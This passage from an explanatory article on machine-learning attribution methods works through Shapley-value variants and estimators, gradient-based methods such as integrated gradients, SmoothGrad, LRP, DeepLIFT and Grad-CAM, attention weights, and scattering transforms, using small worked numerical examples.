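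A third approach uses causal knowledge about the features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) calculates the effects of setting a feature in the world, and separates its direct effect on the prediction from its effect through other features. For the two equal features, if X₁ causes X₂, setting X₂ does not change X₁, and the values are (0.5, 0). If X₂ causes X₁, the values are (0.25, 0.25), and the share of x₂ is entirely indirect. This resolves the dispute when the causal structure is known, but that structure can't be determined from the model and the data alone.

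Both conditional and interventional Shapley values are still in use. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional values, warns that interventional ones can mislead when features depend strongly on each other. KernelSHAP, the best-known general algorithm, still computes interventional values by default. A reader who sees "SHAP values" in a report therefore needs to know which kind they are.

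### Computing the values

An exact calculation needs v for all 2ᵈ sets of features, which is about a million sets for 20 features and a billion for 30. Each v is usually an average over many model runs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact calculation is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The simplest alternative is to estimate the values from a random sample of feature orders. The estimate is right on average, but halving its typical error takes four times as many orders.

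KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets more out of each model run by turning the problem into LIME's weighted regression, with a kernel that gives a set of s features the weight

π(s) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ],

where C(d, s) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, sets of one or three have weight 1/4 and sets of two have weight 1/8. Unlike LIME's own kernel, this one favours nearly empty and nearly full sets alike. For the empty and the full set the weight is infinite, so the surrogate must match the model exactly at both.

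In the running example, those two requirements fix the constant at 0 and make the coefficients sum to 6. The other two corners have equal weight, so the regression minimises (1 − φ₁)² + (2 − φ₂)². Their scores sum to 3, so the coefficients must exceed them by 3 in total. Least squares splits this excess evenly, which gives (2.5, 3.5). Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression always returns the Shapley values if it uses all the sets. If it uses only a sample of them, it returns an estimate, which can differ between runs.

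Decision trees don't require sampling. Whether an input reaches a leaf depends only on the features tested on the path to it, so TreeSHAP can process each leaf separately, counting the feature sets of each size that lead there, and then add up the results. Sarpong and Commey give its running time as proportional to T·L·D², for T trees with L leaves each and depth D. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves each and depth 6, that is about 2.3 million steps, regardless of how many features the data have.

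TreeSHAP also has two versions. One computes interventional values from a reference dataset. The path-dependent version follows both branches wherever a tree tests an unknown feature and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. This roughly approximates the conditional average, but Frye and colleagues found that its results stayed closer to the interventional values. For the two equal features, the path-dependent version would return (0.5, 0), because a tree that never tests x₂ contains no information about it.

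True conditional values are harder to compute, because each set of features needs its own conditional average. One can estimate each average by training a separate regression to predict the model's output from those features alone, but eight features already require 254 regressions. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) instead used TabPFN, a network already trained on over 100 million synthetic datasets that can make predictions for a new table without further training. It was the most accurate method in most of their tests, and in the rest it was slightly less accurate than the best method but much faster. The number of feature sets still grows exponentially with the number of features, so they kept to small numbers of features.

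### Faster estimators

Recent work on sampling uses the fact that Shapley values stay the same if one replaces v(S) by half the difference between v(S) and v(all features not in S), which is called the odd part of v. In the running example, this turns the scores 0, 1, 2 and 6 into −3, −0.5, 0.5 and 3. Now x₁ adds 2.5 and x₂ adds 3.5 in either order. With more features, the amount each one adds still depends on the order, but an estimator can ignore the rest of v. OddSHAP, the method in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), evaluates each set together with its complement and fits a surrogate only to the odd part.

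Most estimators fix the sets to evaluate in advance. ShaplEIG instead selects each new set by how much it should reduce the remaining uncertainty about the Shapley values. This requires fewer model runs, but selecting the sets can take hours or days. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) combined this approach with the odd part and cut the overhead by a factor of up to 1,634 at the same accuracy. The combined method beats non-adaptive ones at equal total time when a single evaluation takes at least about a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations are enough. For faster models, simpler sampling is still better.

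Another recent technique replaces the average over orders with an integral. It switches on each of the other features with probability q. In the running example, x₁ then adds 1 + 3q on average, and x₂ adds 2 + 3q. Averaging these over all q from 0 to 1 gives Shapley values of 2.5 and 3.5. For tree ensembles, a few well-chosen values of q are enough to compute the Shapley values exactly, and a computer can process them in parallel.

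*InstaSHAP* (2025) uses additive models, which are sums of functions of one or a few features and make the Shapley values available immediately. Speed matters more as the number of players grows. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, the players are all the pieces of the question's text and of the image.

### Keeping interactions separate

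Shapley values, by design, do not show interactions. The attribution (2.5, 3.5) would be the same for a purely additive model in which x₁ adds 2.5 and x₂ adds 3.5. An interaction index avoids this by also giving numbers to groups of features. The Shapley–Taylor index, which Sarpong and Commey describe, covers groups up to a size k that the user chooses. With k = 2, the running example gets 1 for x₁, 2 for x₂ and 3 for the pair, which captures the full structure of the four corners.

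The effects of interactions among more than k features still have to be divided among smaller groups. For x₁·x₂·x₃ with k = 2, each pair gets 1/3, although no pair has any effect without the third feature. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 435 for 30 features to 4,950 for 100. Researchers have extended TreeSHAP to compute interactions in trees, but a person still has to read all the resulting values.

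### Which question do the shares answer?

Kumar and colleagues object that even when the value function is settled and the computation is exact, Shapley values don't answer any clear question a user would have. In the running example, x₂ gets 3.5, but switching it on adds either 2 or 5 to the score, depending on x₁. Someone who wants to change an outcome needs the number for their own value of x₁ rather than the average.

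Shapley values can reveal little about a prediction. For example, if a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the prediction, even if one value is a hundred times as large as another. The average prediction is also an odd baseline, since there may be no actual case with that prediction.

People also tend to explain events selectively. Kumar and colleagues borrow a philosopher's example of a beetle that grows long wings at a certain temperature if it has either of two mutations. People prefer to explain the long wings by the temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. For a beetle with both mutations, Shapley values would give the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. These values rank the temperature first but don't show that it was necessary.

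*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes this criticism more precise for models whose inputs and output are all yes or no. It calls a feature relevant if it appears in some minimal rule that guarantees the prediction, much like an anchor with perfect precision. It proves that irrelevant features can have larger Shapley values than relevant ones. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the values to rank features by relevance in this sense, though Shapley's axioms don't guarantee such a ranking.

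Defenders of Shapley values respond to the objection by specifying a question the values can answer, and accept that they answer only that question. Chen and colleagues argue that having two value functions is not a flaw, because each is meaningful in its proper context. Interventional values can explain why an input scored differently from a stated reference. A well-chosen reference, such as approved applicants, makes this a comparison someone might care about, although it still doesn't give the applicant a course of action.

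Frye and colleagues tested experimentally what conditional values mean. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs, then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten. The average gain in accuracy from adding a drug to a subset closely matched the drug's conditional value in the original forest, averaged over the data. The averaged values therefore measured how much each drug helps to predict LSD use. This match depends on the model having learned the data well, and it holds for averages over many people, not for the explanation of any one prediction.

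## How are attributions computed from inside a neural network?

The methods described so far need only a model's predictions, but explaining one image with them can take thousands of model runs. In a neural network, the backward pass, which is also used in training, can find the slope of the score with respect to every input feature at once. The network is a chain of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them, and the backward pass works through these layers in reverse. It takes only a few times as long as a prediction, however many features there are, but it requires access to the network's weights.

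### The gradient

The gradient is the list of these slopes, ∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂x_d. Each slope is the change in the score per unit change in one feature, when that change is very small. In the running example, the slopes are 1 + 3x₂² and 2 + 6x₁x₂, so the gradient at (1, 1) is (4, 8). When the input is an image, a picture of the slopes is called a saliency map.

A slope measures sensitivity, which differs from contribution even in a linear model. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments that grow by factors of 1.05 and 10. The second has the larger slope, so the next dollar would earn more there. But if someone has invested $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the final capital and the second only $10,000.

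Gradient times input computes these contributions by multiplying each slope by the feature's value, which implicitly uses zero as the reference input. It is exact for a linear model without a constant term, but in the running example it gives (4, 8), which sums to 12 instead of 6, because the slopes are steeper at (1, 1) than along the path from (0, 0).

The opposite error occurs where the score has levelled off. Most of the networks discussed here use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The one-feature network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 its slope is 0, so the gradient assigns the feature zero, even though the feature raised the score from 0 to 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network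 with two inputs that levels off once their sum reaches 1. When both inputs are 1, the gradient and occlusion each assign zero to both.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid both errors by averaging each slope along the straight line from the reference input to the actual one:

φⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ( x′ + t·(x − x′) ) dt.

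In the running example, the line passes through the points (t, t), where the slopes are 1 + 3t² and 2 + 6t². Their averages from t = 0 to t = 1 are 2 and 4, so the integrated gradients are (2, 4), which sum to 6. For the network that levels off, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is therefore 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output.

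Completeness follows from the chain rule. The score changes along the line at the rate Σ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)·∂f/∂xⱼ, and the integral of this rate is the total change, f(x) − f(x′). The same argument works for a curved path.

A computer approximates the integral by a sum. It evaluates the gradient at m equally spaced points, t = 1/m, 2/m, …, 1, and averages the results. For the running example this gives:

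| Steps m | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 4.81 | 7.22 |
| 20 | 2.08 | 4.15 | 6.23 |
| 100 | 2.02 | 4.03 | 6.05 |

With one step, the method is gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the error below 5%. They recommend comparing the sum of the attributions with f(x) − f(x′) and adding steps if the two disagree. Evaluating the gradient in the middle of each step makes the sum much more accurate. In this example, five midpoints give a sum of 5.97.

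### Why the result differs from the Shapley values

Shapley values gave (2.5, 3.5) for the same prediction and reference input. The results differ only because the two methods divide the interaction effect of 3 differently. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the general rule for a product of powers, with each feature measured from its reference value. Integrated gradients divide the product in proportion to the exponents. Shapley values divide it equally among the features that occur in it, because they use only the corners, where each feature has either its actual value or its reference value. In the term 3·x₁·x₂², the exponents are 1 and 2, so integrated gradients split the 3 into 1 and 2, while Shapley values split it into 1.5 and 1.5.

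Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find it more equitable to divide credit in proportion to the exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂, this gives x₁ 100/101 of the credit, and they call the equal split naive. But the exponent depends on how one records the feature. If the data contained a square's area u = x₂² instead of its side x₂, the same model would be x₁ + 2√u + 3·x₁·u, and integrated gradients would return (2.5, 3.5), while the Shapley values would not change. Converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, however, does not change integrated gradients, because it only stretches and shifts the scale.

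The two methods can also disagree. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at the input (1, 3) with (0, 0) as the reference, integrated gradients assign the whole score of 1 to x₁, while Shapley values assign 1/2 to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". Integrated gradients are unstable when the two inputs are nearly equal. They assign everything to x₁ at (1, 1.01) and everything to x₂ at (1.01, 1). At (1, 1) they are undefined, because the straight line from the reference to the input runs along x₁ = x₂, where the function has no gradient.

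Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that theirs is the only single-path method that treats interchangeable features equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report counterexamples found by other researchers. The condition applies only when the two features share the same starting and ending values, so in all other cases the path need not be straight. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair the theorem by also requiring that a change of units leave the attributions unchanged, and by considering only paths on which no feature reverses direction. The repaired theorem still doesn't exclude Shapley values, which average over many paths, each changing the features one at a time in a different order.

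### Other reference inputs and other paths

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference input that contains no information and has a score near zero, such as a black image. A low score alone isn't enough. For example, a microscope image with a tiny adversarial change may score zero for "elephant", but attributions computed with it as the reference would partly reflect that change.

With a black reference, black pixels get zero attribution, because the factor xⱼ − x′ⱼ is zero for them. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out the same defect in gradient times input. If the network correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, the map can never highlight the ball. Sarpong and Commey list common alternatives to a black reference, including the average input, a sample from the training data and a blurred copy of the image. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar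 and colleagues used either the typical frequency of each letter or shuffled copies of the sequence.

Blur IG, introduced in *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020), changes the path as well. It starts from a copy of the image so blurred that nothing is recognisable and gradually sharpens it. The black ball starts out grey, so its pixels change along the way and can receive attributions. (One can also take gradients with respect to wavelet coefficients, which describe detail of different sizes, instead of pixels.)

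Guided IG chooses the path using the model's slopes. At each step, it moves only the features with the smallest slopes, for example the lowest 10% (*Guided Integrated Gradients*, 2021). This is meant to avoid regions with steep slopes, which add noise to the map. In the running example, x₁ has the smaller slope from (0, 0) until it reaches 1, so x₁ moves first and x₂ moves second. The resulting attribution, (1, 5), is complete, and the maps in the original experiments were much less noisy. But the method uses only one of the two orders that Shapley values average over, and it picks that order merely because x₁ had the smaller slope at the start.

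### SmoothGrad

Saliency maps of photographs usually look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues followed the slopes for a single pixel while changing an image so slightly that nobody could see the difference. The slopes fluctuated sharply, although the classification stayed correct throughout. SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x + noise),

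where ∇f is the gradient and the noise is random and normally distributed. A standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and more than 50 copies brought little visible improvement.

Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because they had no correct answer to compare them with. They acknowledged that the speckles might accurately show what the network computes, in which case smoothing would remove real information. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining noise, up to about 13%, to copies whose pixel values fall outside the valid range.

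SmoothGrad does not solve the problems that integrated gradients address. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, the average gradient in the running example is about (4.1, 8), so multiplying it by the input still gives roughly twice the correct total. For the network that levels off at x = 1, nearly all noisy copies of x = 2 remain on the flat part, so the attribution stays at zero.

### Passing relevance back through the layers

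Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score at the output and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require each layer's relevances to add up to the same total. Many rules satisfy this, including some that make every pixel count in favour of the prediction. Their basic rule gives each neuron's relevance R to its inputs in proportion to what they supplied:

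share of input i = R · aᵢwᵢ / Σ aₕwₕ,

where aᵢ is the input's value, wᵢ is its weight, and the sum covers all the neuron's inputs. An input that pushed against the total receives a share with the opposite sign. Since the denominator can be close to zero, a common variant called ε-LRP adds a small number ε to it. In the version that Ancona and colleagues analyse, the denominator also includes the neuron's bias, the constant added to its weighted sum, so the bias absorbs some of the relevance.

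DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, propagates differences from a reference input. It runs the network on both inputs and records how much each neuron's output changes. Its Rescale rule then replaces the slope of each nonlinear function with the ratio

(change in output) / (change in input).

The single neuron y = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) shows how the rules differ at the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference. The weighted sum, including the bias, rises from −1 to 2, and the output rises from 0 to 2, so the Rescale ratio is 2/3.

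| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 2 | none |
| LRP with the bias in the denominator | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| LRP, basic rule | 2/3 | 4/3 | none |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 2/3 | 4/3 | none |
| Integrated gradients | 2/3 | 4/3 | none |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 3/2 | none |

The difference between gradient times input and DeepLIFT is more serious when the bias is large. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.01, the output is 0.01, but gradient times input assigns 10.01 to x, while DeepLIFT assigns 0.01.

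The Rescale rule can also miss the contribution of an input that matters. If a network computes min(x₁, x₂) as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the rule assigns everything to the smaller input, as integrated gradients do. Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats the positive and negative parts of a neuron's input as two players and calculates their Shapley values. For the minimum, RevealCancel gives each input half. They tested the rules on artificial DNA sequences planted with patterns that two proteins bind to. When the network had to detect that both patterns were present, a task much like taking a minimum, the Rescale rule, integrated gradients and gradient times input sometimes gave one planted pattern a total attribution of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the network's fully connected layer corrected this.

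LRP and DeepLIFT also depend on how a network carries out its calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks that return the same output for every input:

ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )  and  ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) ).

At (3, 1), both networks return 1. With zeros as the reference, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. Integrated gradients give (1.5, −0.5) for both, because they depend only on the function a network computes. The difference between DeepLIFT's results is a problem for anyone comparing two models, though it might not matter to someone who wants to know how one particular network reached its output.

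Two older techniques, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, also alter the backward pass by discarding negative values at each ReLU. Their maps are sharp, but Deng and colleagues cite a proof that these techniques recover the input image instead of showing how the network produces its output. Results like this are one reason researchers began testing saliency maps on networks with randomised weights.

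### When the methods coincide

Ancona and colleagues showed that gradient times input, integrated gradients, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule all multiply a feature's value, or its distance from the reference, by some kind of slope. This makes it possible to state when they agree, leaving aside the tiny effect of ε:

- In a linear model without a constant term, and with zeros as the reference, all four are identical, and occlusion gives the same result.
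- If every nonlinear function is a ReLU, ε-LRP equals gradient times input.
- If the network has no biases and each nonlinear function returns 0 for an input of 0, ε-LRP equals DeepLIFT with zeros as the reference.
- Within a single layer, the Rescale rule equals integrated gradients, as *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves. Over several layers it is only an approximation.

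In a ReLU network without biases, all four methods therefore give the same attributions if the reference is zero. Doubling the input of such a network doubles the output of every layer, so the slopes are the same all along the line from zero to the input, and averaging them changes nothing.

Although most real networks have biases, Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT was usually a good and much faster approximation of integrated gradients. ε-LRP produced no meaningful maps for networks with sigmoid functions. It uses the ratio of a function's output to its input, which becomes enormous near zero because a sigmoid returns 0.5 for an input of 0. Shrikumar and colleagues found that integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input at picking which pixels to erase to turn one handwritten digit into another. Levelled-off scores may therefore matter less on simple tasks than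 the constructed examples suggest.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter, or channel, produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responded at each position. Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at one of the last convolutional layers instead of continuing to the pixels. The method has three steps.

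1. Calculate the slope of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map Aₖ.
2. Average the slopes over the Z cells of each map to get one weight per channel: αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂f/∂Aₖ(i, j).
3. Add up the weighted maps, set negative totals to zero, and enlarge the result to the size of the image: heat(i, j) = ReLU( Σ αₖ·Aₖ(i, j) ).

The heatmap is coarse. If the feature maps have 14 × 14 cells and the image has 224 × 224 pixels, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels. *Grad-CAM* also multiplies the heatmap by a guided-backpropagation map to add fine detail, but the product has the same faults as that map.

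Grad-CAM generalises an older method, class activation mapping, which works only if the network averages each final feature map and feeds the averages into one linear layer. For these networks, *Grad-CAM* proves that the two methods use the same weights, apart from a constant factor. The heatmap is then easy to interpret because its cells, before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, add up to the class score, apart from that factor and the bias.

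In other networks the weights are an approximation. If a channel supports the class in the upper half of the image and counts against it in the lower half, its slopes can average to zero, and the channel disappears from the heatmap. The final ReLU also removes any evidence against the class from the map.

### Attention weights

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represent each token as a vector, or list of numbers. In an attention step, each token receives a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens. Readers may be tempted to treat the weights as importance scores because they are positive, sum to 1, and are available after every prediction without extra computation. Deng and colleagues list attention-based attribution as a separate family of methods, which differ in how they combine the weights from the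 many attention steps.

Attention weights are an exact record of one part of the calculation, but they omit the rest. If a token with weight 0.9 supplies the value 0 and a token with weight 0.1 supplies the value 10, the weighted average is 1, and all of it comes from the second token. Sundararajan and colleagues object that attention is only one of several routes from an input token to the output. They were referring to an older type of network with a memory, but the objection also applies to transformers, where each token's own vector bypasses the attention step and, after the first layer, every vector already mixes information from several tokens. Attention weights also cannot be negative, and they are the same whichever possible answer is being explained.

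### Transformers and large language models

Researchers now apply attribution methods to vision transformers, image generators and large language models, according to Deng and colleagues' 2025 survey. Plain gradients and integrated gradients work on these networks unchanged because they need only derivatives. LRP and DeepLIFT need new rules because their original rules cover only weighted sums with fixed weights. In an attention step, both the attention weight and the vector it multiplies depend on the input.

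Ancona and colleagues met this problem in LSTMs, older networks with a memory, which also multiply internal signals. Their test function ReLU(x₁ − 1)·ReLU(x₂) returns 2 at (3, 1), but the Rescale rule with zeros as the reference gives 2 to each feature, a total of 4, because each factor receives credit for the whole product. A special rule for products can restore the correct total, for instance by giving each factor half the credit or giving it all to one of them. Such rules made LRP usable on LSTMs. But the choice of rule is a further assumption, and it affects the result at every attention step.

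For text, the features are the numbers in each token's vector, and summing their attributions gives one number per token. The usual reference input sets these vectors to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that this input doesn't correspond to any real text. They defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. The points along the path don't correspond to real text either, so integrated gradients also depend on inputs unlike the training data.

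The length of the output adds the most computation. A classifier has one score to explain, but a language model calculates a new set of probabilities for every token it writes. When Sundararajan and colleagues explained a translation system, they attributed each output token separately, tracing the German "und" mostly to the English "and". They needed 100 to 1,000 steps because the network was highly nonlinear. At 100 steps per token, a 200-token answer takes 20,000 gradient calculations, compared with 200 for gradient times input. Explaining the probability of the whole answer at once takes only 100, but doesn't show which part of the prompt led to which part of the answer.

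## What is a scattering transform, and can its features be interpreted?

A scattering transform turns an image or a sound recording into a list of numbers by a fixed sequence of filtering, taking absolute values and averaging. The filters are chosen in advance, and a classifier learns only how to combine the numbers. In a network explained with Grad-CAM, the filters are learned in training and have no assigned meaning, so Grad-CAM shows which channels raised a score but not what those channels respond to. Mallat developed the theory of scattering transforms in *Group Invariant Scattering* (2011), and Bruna and Mallat applied it to image classification in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (2012).

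### Why filter, take absolute values and average?

A filter ψ is a short list of weights. Sliding it along a signal x and adding up the weighted samples at each position gives a filtered signal, written x ⋆ ψ. A wavelet is a filter shaped like a short wave. Its weights sum to zero, so its output is zero on constant stretches of the signal, and it responds to detail about as wide as the wave. Stretching one wavelet by successive factors of two gives wavelets at different scales, and for images, rotating it gives wavelets at different orientations.

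A classifier usually shouldn't depend on exactly where a pattern lies, and averaging over positions removes that dependence. But the average of a wavelet-filtered signal is always zero, because the wavelet's weights sum to zero. Mallat points out that adding another linear step doesn't change this if the step treats all positions alike. Taking absolute values before averaging keeps the positive and negative values from canceling out.

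The signal (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) has a single pulse and is circular, meaning that the last sample is next to the first. A filter that subtracts the previous sample from each sample gives (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), which averages 0. The absolute values average 2/8 = 0.25. If the pulse moves, the two 1s move with it, and the average is still 0.25.

This average loses a lot of information, though, because it measures how much fine detail there is but not how it is arranged. For example, two pulses two samples apart give the absolute values (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and two pulses four samples apart give (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0), but both average 0.5.

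The scattering transform recovers some of the arrangement by taking the absolute values from before the averaging step and filtering them again with a wider wavelet. Suppose this wavelet's weights are four +1s followed by four −1s. For pulses two apart, the results around the circle are 4, 2, 0, −2, −4, −2, 0 and 2, and their absolute values average 2. For pulses four apart, the values in any half of the circle have the same sum as those in the other half, so every result is 0.

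| Signal | First-order average | Second-order average |
|---|---|---|
| One pulse | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Two pulses, 2 apart | 0.5 | 2 |
| Two pulses, 3 apart | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two pulses, 4 apart | 0.5 | 0 |

None of these numbers changes if the whole signal rotates around the circle, yet the second-order average distinguishes the three spacings.

### The full definition

For an image, let ψ(j, θ) be the wavelet with scale 2ʲ and orientation θ, and let φ be a smooth averaging window about 2ᴶ pixels wide. The coefficients are

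zeroth order: S₀ = x ⋆ φ

first order: S₁(j₁, θ₁) = |x ⋆ ψ(j₁, θ₁)| ⋆ φ

second order: S₂(j₁, θ₁, j₂, θ₂) = | |x ⋆ ψ(j₁, θ₁)| ⋆ ψ(j₂, θ₂) | ⋆ φ.

Each window has its own set of coefficients. In practice, the wavelets are complex-valued, which means each consists of two waves offset by a quarter of a cycle. If their responses are a and b, the absolute value is √(a² + b²), which follows the strength of an oscillation but not its individual peaks and troughs.

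A sequence of wavelets, such as (j₁, θ₁) followed by (j₂, θ₂), is a path. Taking the absolute value replaces a fast oscillation with its slower outline, so the second wavelet finds little unless it is coarser than the first. With J scales and L orientations, that leaves L·J first-order paths, and J(J − 1)/2 pairs of scales with L² pairs of orientations each. The total is

1 + LJ + L²J(J − 1)/2.

For J = 3 and L = 8, this gives 1 + 24 + 192 = 217 coefficients for each window of a greyscale image. *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko, 2017) transformed the three colour channels separately, which gave 651 coefficients per window.

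The same step could continue to third order and beyond, but those orders would add little. Bruna and Mallat measured how the energy (the sum of squares) of ordinary photographs divides among the orders. With 8-pixel windows, the zeroth order held 76%, the first 22% and the second 1.5%. With 128-pixel windows, the first order held 73%, the second 22% and the third less than 4%. The zeroth order held nothing with the larger windows because they had subtracted each image's average. The second order therefore matters more as the window grows.

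Waldspurger (2016), in *Exponential decay of scattering coefficients*, proved for one-dimensional signals that each layer is nearly insensitive to a wider range of low frequencies than the layer before it, which explains why the later layers contain so little. The proof doesn't cover real-valued wavelets, such as the two filters in the eight-sample example, and with these the shift towards slower variation may not occur.

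### What the theory guarantees

Mallat proved three properties, for suitable wavelets. First, the transform never increases the distance between two signals, so adding a little noise changes the coefficients at most by the size of the noise. Second, the effect of shifting a signal tends to zero as the averaging window grows. Third, small deformations have small effects. Suppose a deformation moves the content at each point u of an image by τ(u). Leaving out a minor term, Bruna and Mallat state the bound as

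‖S(deformed x) − S(x)‖ ≤ C · m · ‖x‖ · ( max|τ| / 2ᴶ + max|∇τ| ),

where ‖x‖ is the size of the signal, m is the number of layers and C is a constant. The first term in the brackets is the largest displacement relative to the window. The second, the largest rate at which the displacement changes from place to place, measures stretching and bending. For handwritten digits, this means that a slightly slanted 3 has nearly the same coefficients as an upright one. The theorem doesn't give a value for C, so it guarantees that the change is at worst proportional to the deformation, not that it is below any particular number.

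Simpler features lack at least one of these properties. The Fourier transform splits a signal into endless waves whose strengths don't change when the signal shifts. But a 1% stretch changes a wave with 10 cycles by only 0.1 cycles and one with 1,000 cycles by 10, enough to make it look like a different wave. Wavelets avoid this because the range of frequencies each one covers widens in proportion to its frequency. *Bayesian Scattering* (2026), which proposes scattering features as a baseline for estimating uncertainty on images, notes that aligning every image on its maximum removes shifts but is highly unstable under noise, and that averaging ordinary filter outputs over the whole image may discard crucial information.

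### What a single coefficient means

A first-order coefficient measures how much detail of one size and orientation a window contains. Bruna and Mallat compare these coefficients to SIFT, an older hand-designed description of images that adds up the strength of edges in each of eight directions. Second-order coefficients describe how such detail is arranged. According to *Classification with Invariant Scattering Representations* (Bruna and Mallat, 2011), they measure which pairs of scales and directions occur together, and this can distinguish a corner from an edge.

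In a more familiar example from sound, two tones at 440 and 444 Hz produce a beat, a rise and fall in loudness four times a second. The first-order coefficients measure the tones' strength in a band of frequencies, and the second-order coefficients measure the beat. Together, the coefficients show how far apart the tones are but not their exact pitches.

*Phase-Aware Wavelet-Based-Scattering Encoder-Decoder for Dense Predictions* (2026) describes each scattering coefficient as energy at a known scale, orientation and location. Learned features usually cannot be described this specifically. The paper claims interpretability only for the fixed transform, because the layers that turn the coefficients into predictions are learned.

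If the classifier is linear, the attribution formula for linear models applies exactly to the scattering coefficients. Adding up the coefficients' contributions at one scale shows how much of the score depends on detail of that size. The solar panel study in the next section also attributes predictions by scale. Dividing the coefficients' contributions among pixels again requires choosing a reference input and a path, because each coefficient is a nonlinear function of many pixels.

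A coefficient can be hard to interpret even when its definition is exact. In the eight-sample example, a second-order average of 0 can come from two pulses four samples apart or from an empty signal. An average of 1 can come from two pulses that are three samples apart or adjacent, and only the first-order average distinguishes these two cases. Absolute values also discard the sign, so a light line on a dark background has the same coefficients above the zeroth order as a dark line on a light background with the same contrast.

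In *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning*, Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues (2018) tested how much of an image can be recovered from its coefficients. They started from random noise and adjusted it over 200 steps to match its coefficients to those of a photograph. With J from 2 to 4, the result resembled the photograph. With J = 5 or 6, the coefficients still matched almost perfectly, but several corners and borders were missing or wrong, so very different images can have nearly the same coefficients. From J = 7, only some of the textures were recognisable. With eight orientations, J = 5 is also the smallest J that gives fewer coefficients than pixel values (2,043 against 3,072 for each 32 × 32 block of a colour image).

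Known features can also make the first learned layer easier to analyse. In their 2017 network, Oyallon and colleagues knew the orientation of each input to that layer, so they could examine how its weights varied with angle. The weights mostly varied slowly, which indicates that the layer had learned to ignore small local rotations. When they rewrote the weights as sums of waves over the angles, they could set 80% of the coefficients to zero and lose only about 2 percentage points of accuracy. They analysed only this layer and left the next two for later work.

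### Searching for signals that reveal a class

Saito and Weber (2025) start from the same difficulty in *Explainable and Class-Revealing Signal Feature Extraction via Scattering Transform*. They had obtained excellent results classifying sonar echoes, textures and music with scattering features, but could not tell which features of the original signals were responsible, because a classifier's weights identify only the important paths, and a path is just a list of filters.

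They therefore search for a signal that the classifier assigns to class k with high probability pₖ:

minimise over x:  1/pₖ(x) + μ·‖x‖₁ + ν·‖∇x‖₂.

The second term is the sum of the absolute sample values and favours signals that are mostly zero. The third favours smooth signals. The weights μ and ν have to be chosen by hand. The scattering transform's gradients jump, so they are of little use here. The search instead keeps a population of candidate signals and repeatedly combines and selects among them.

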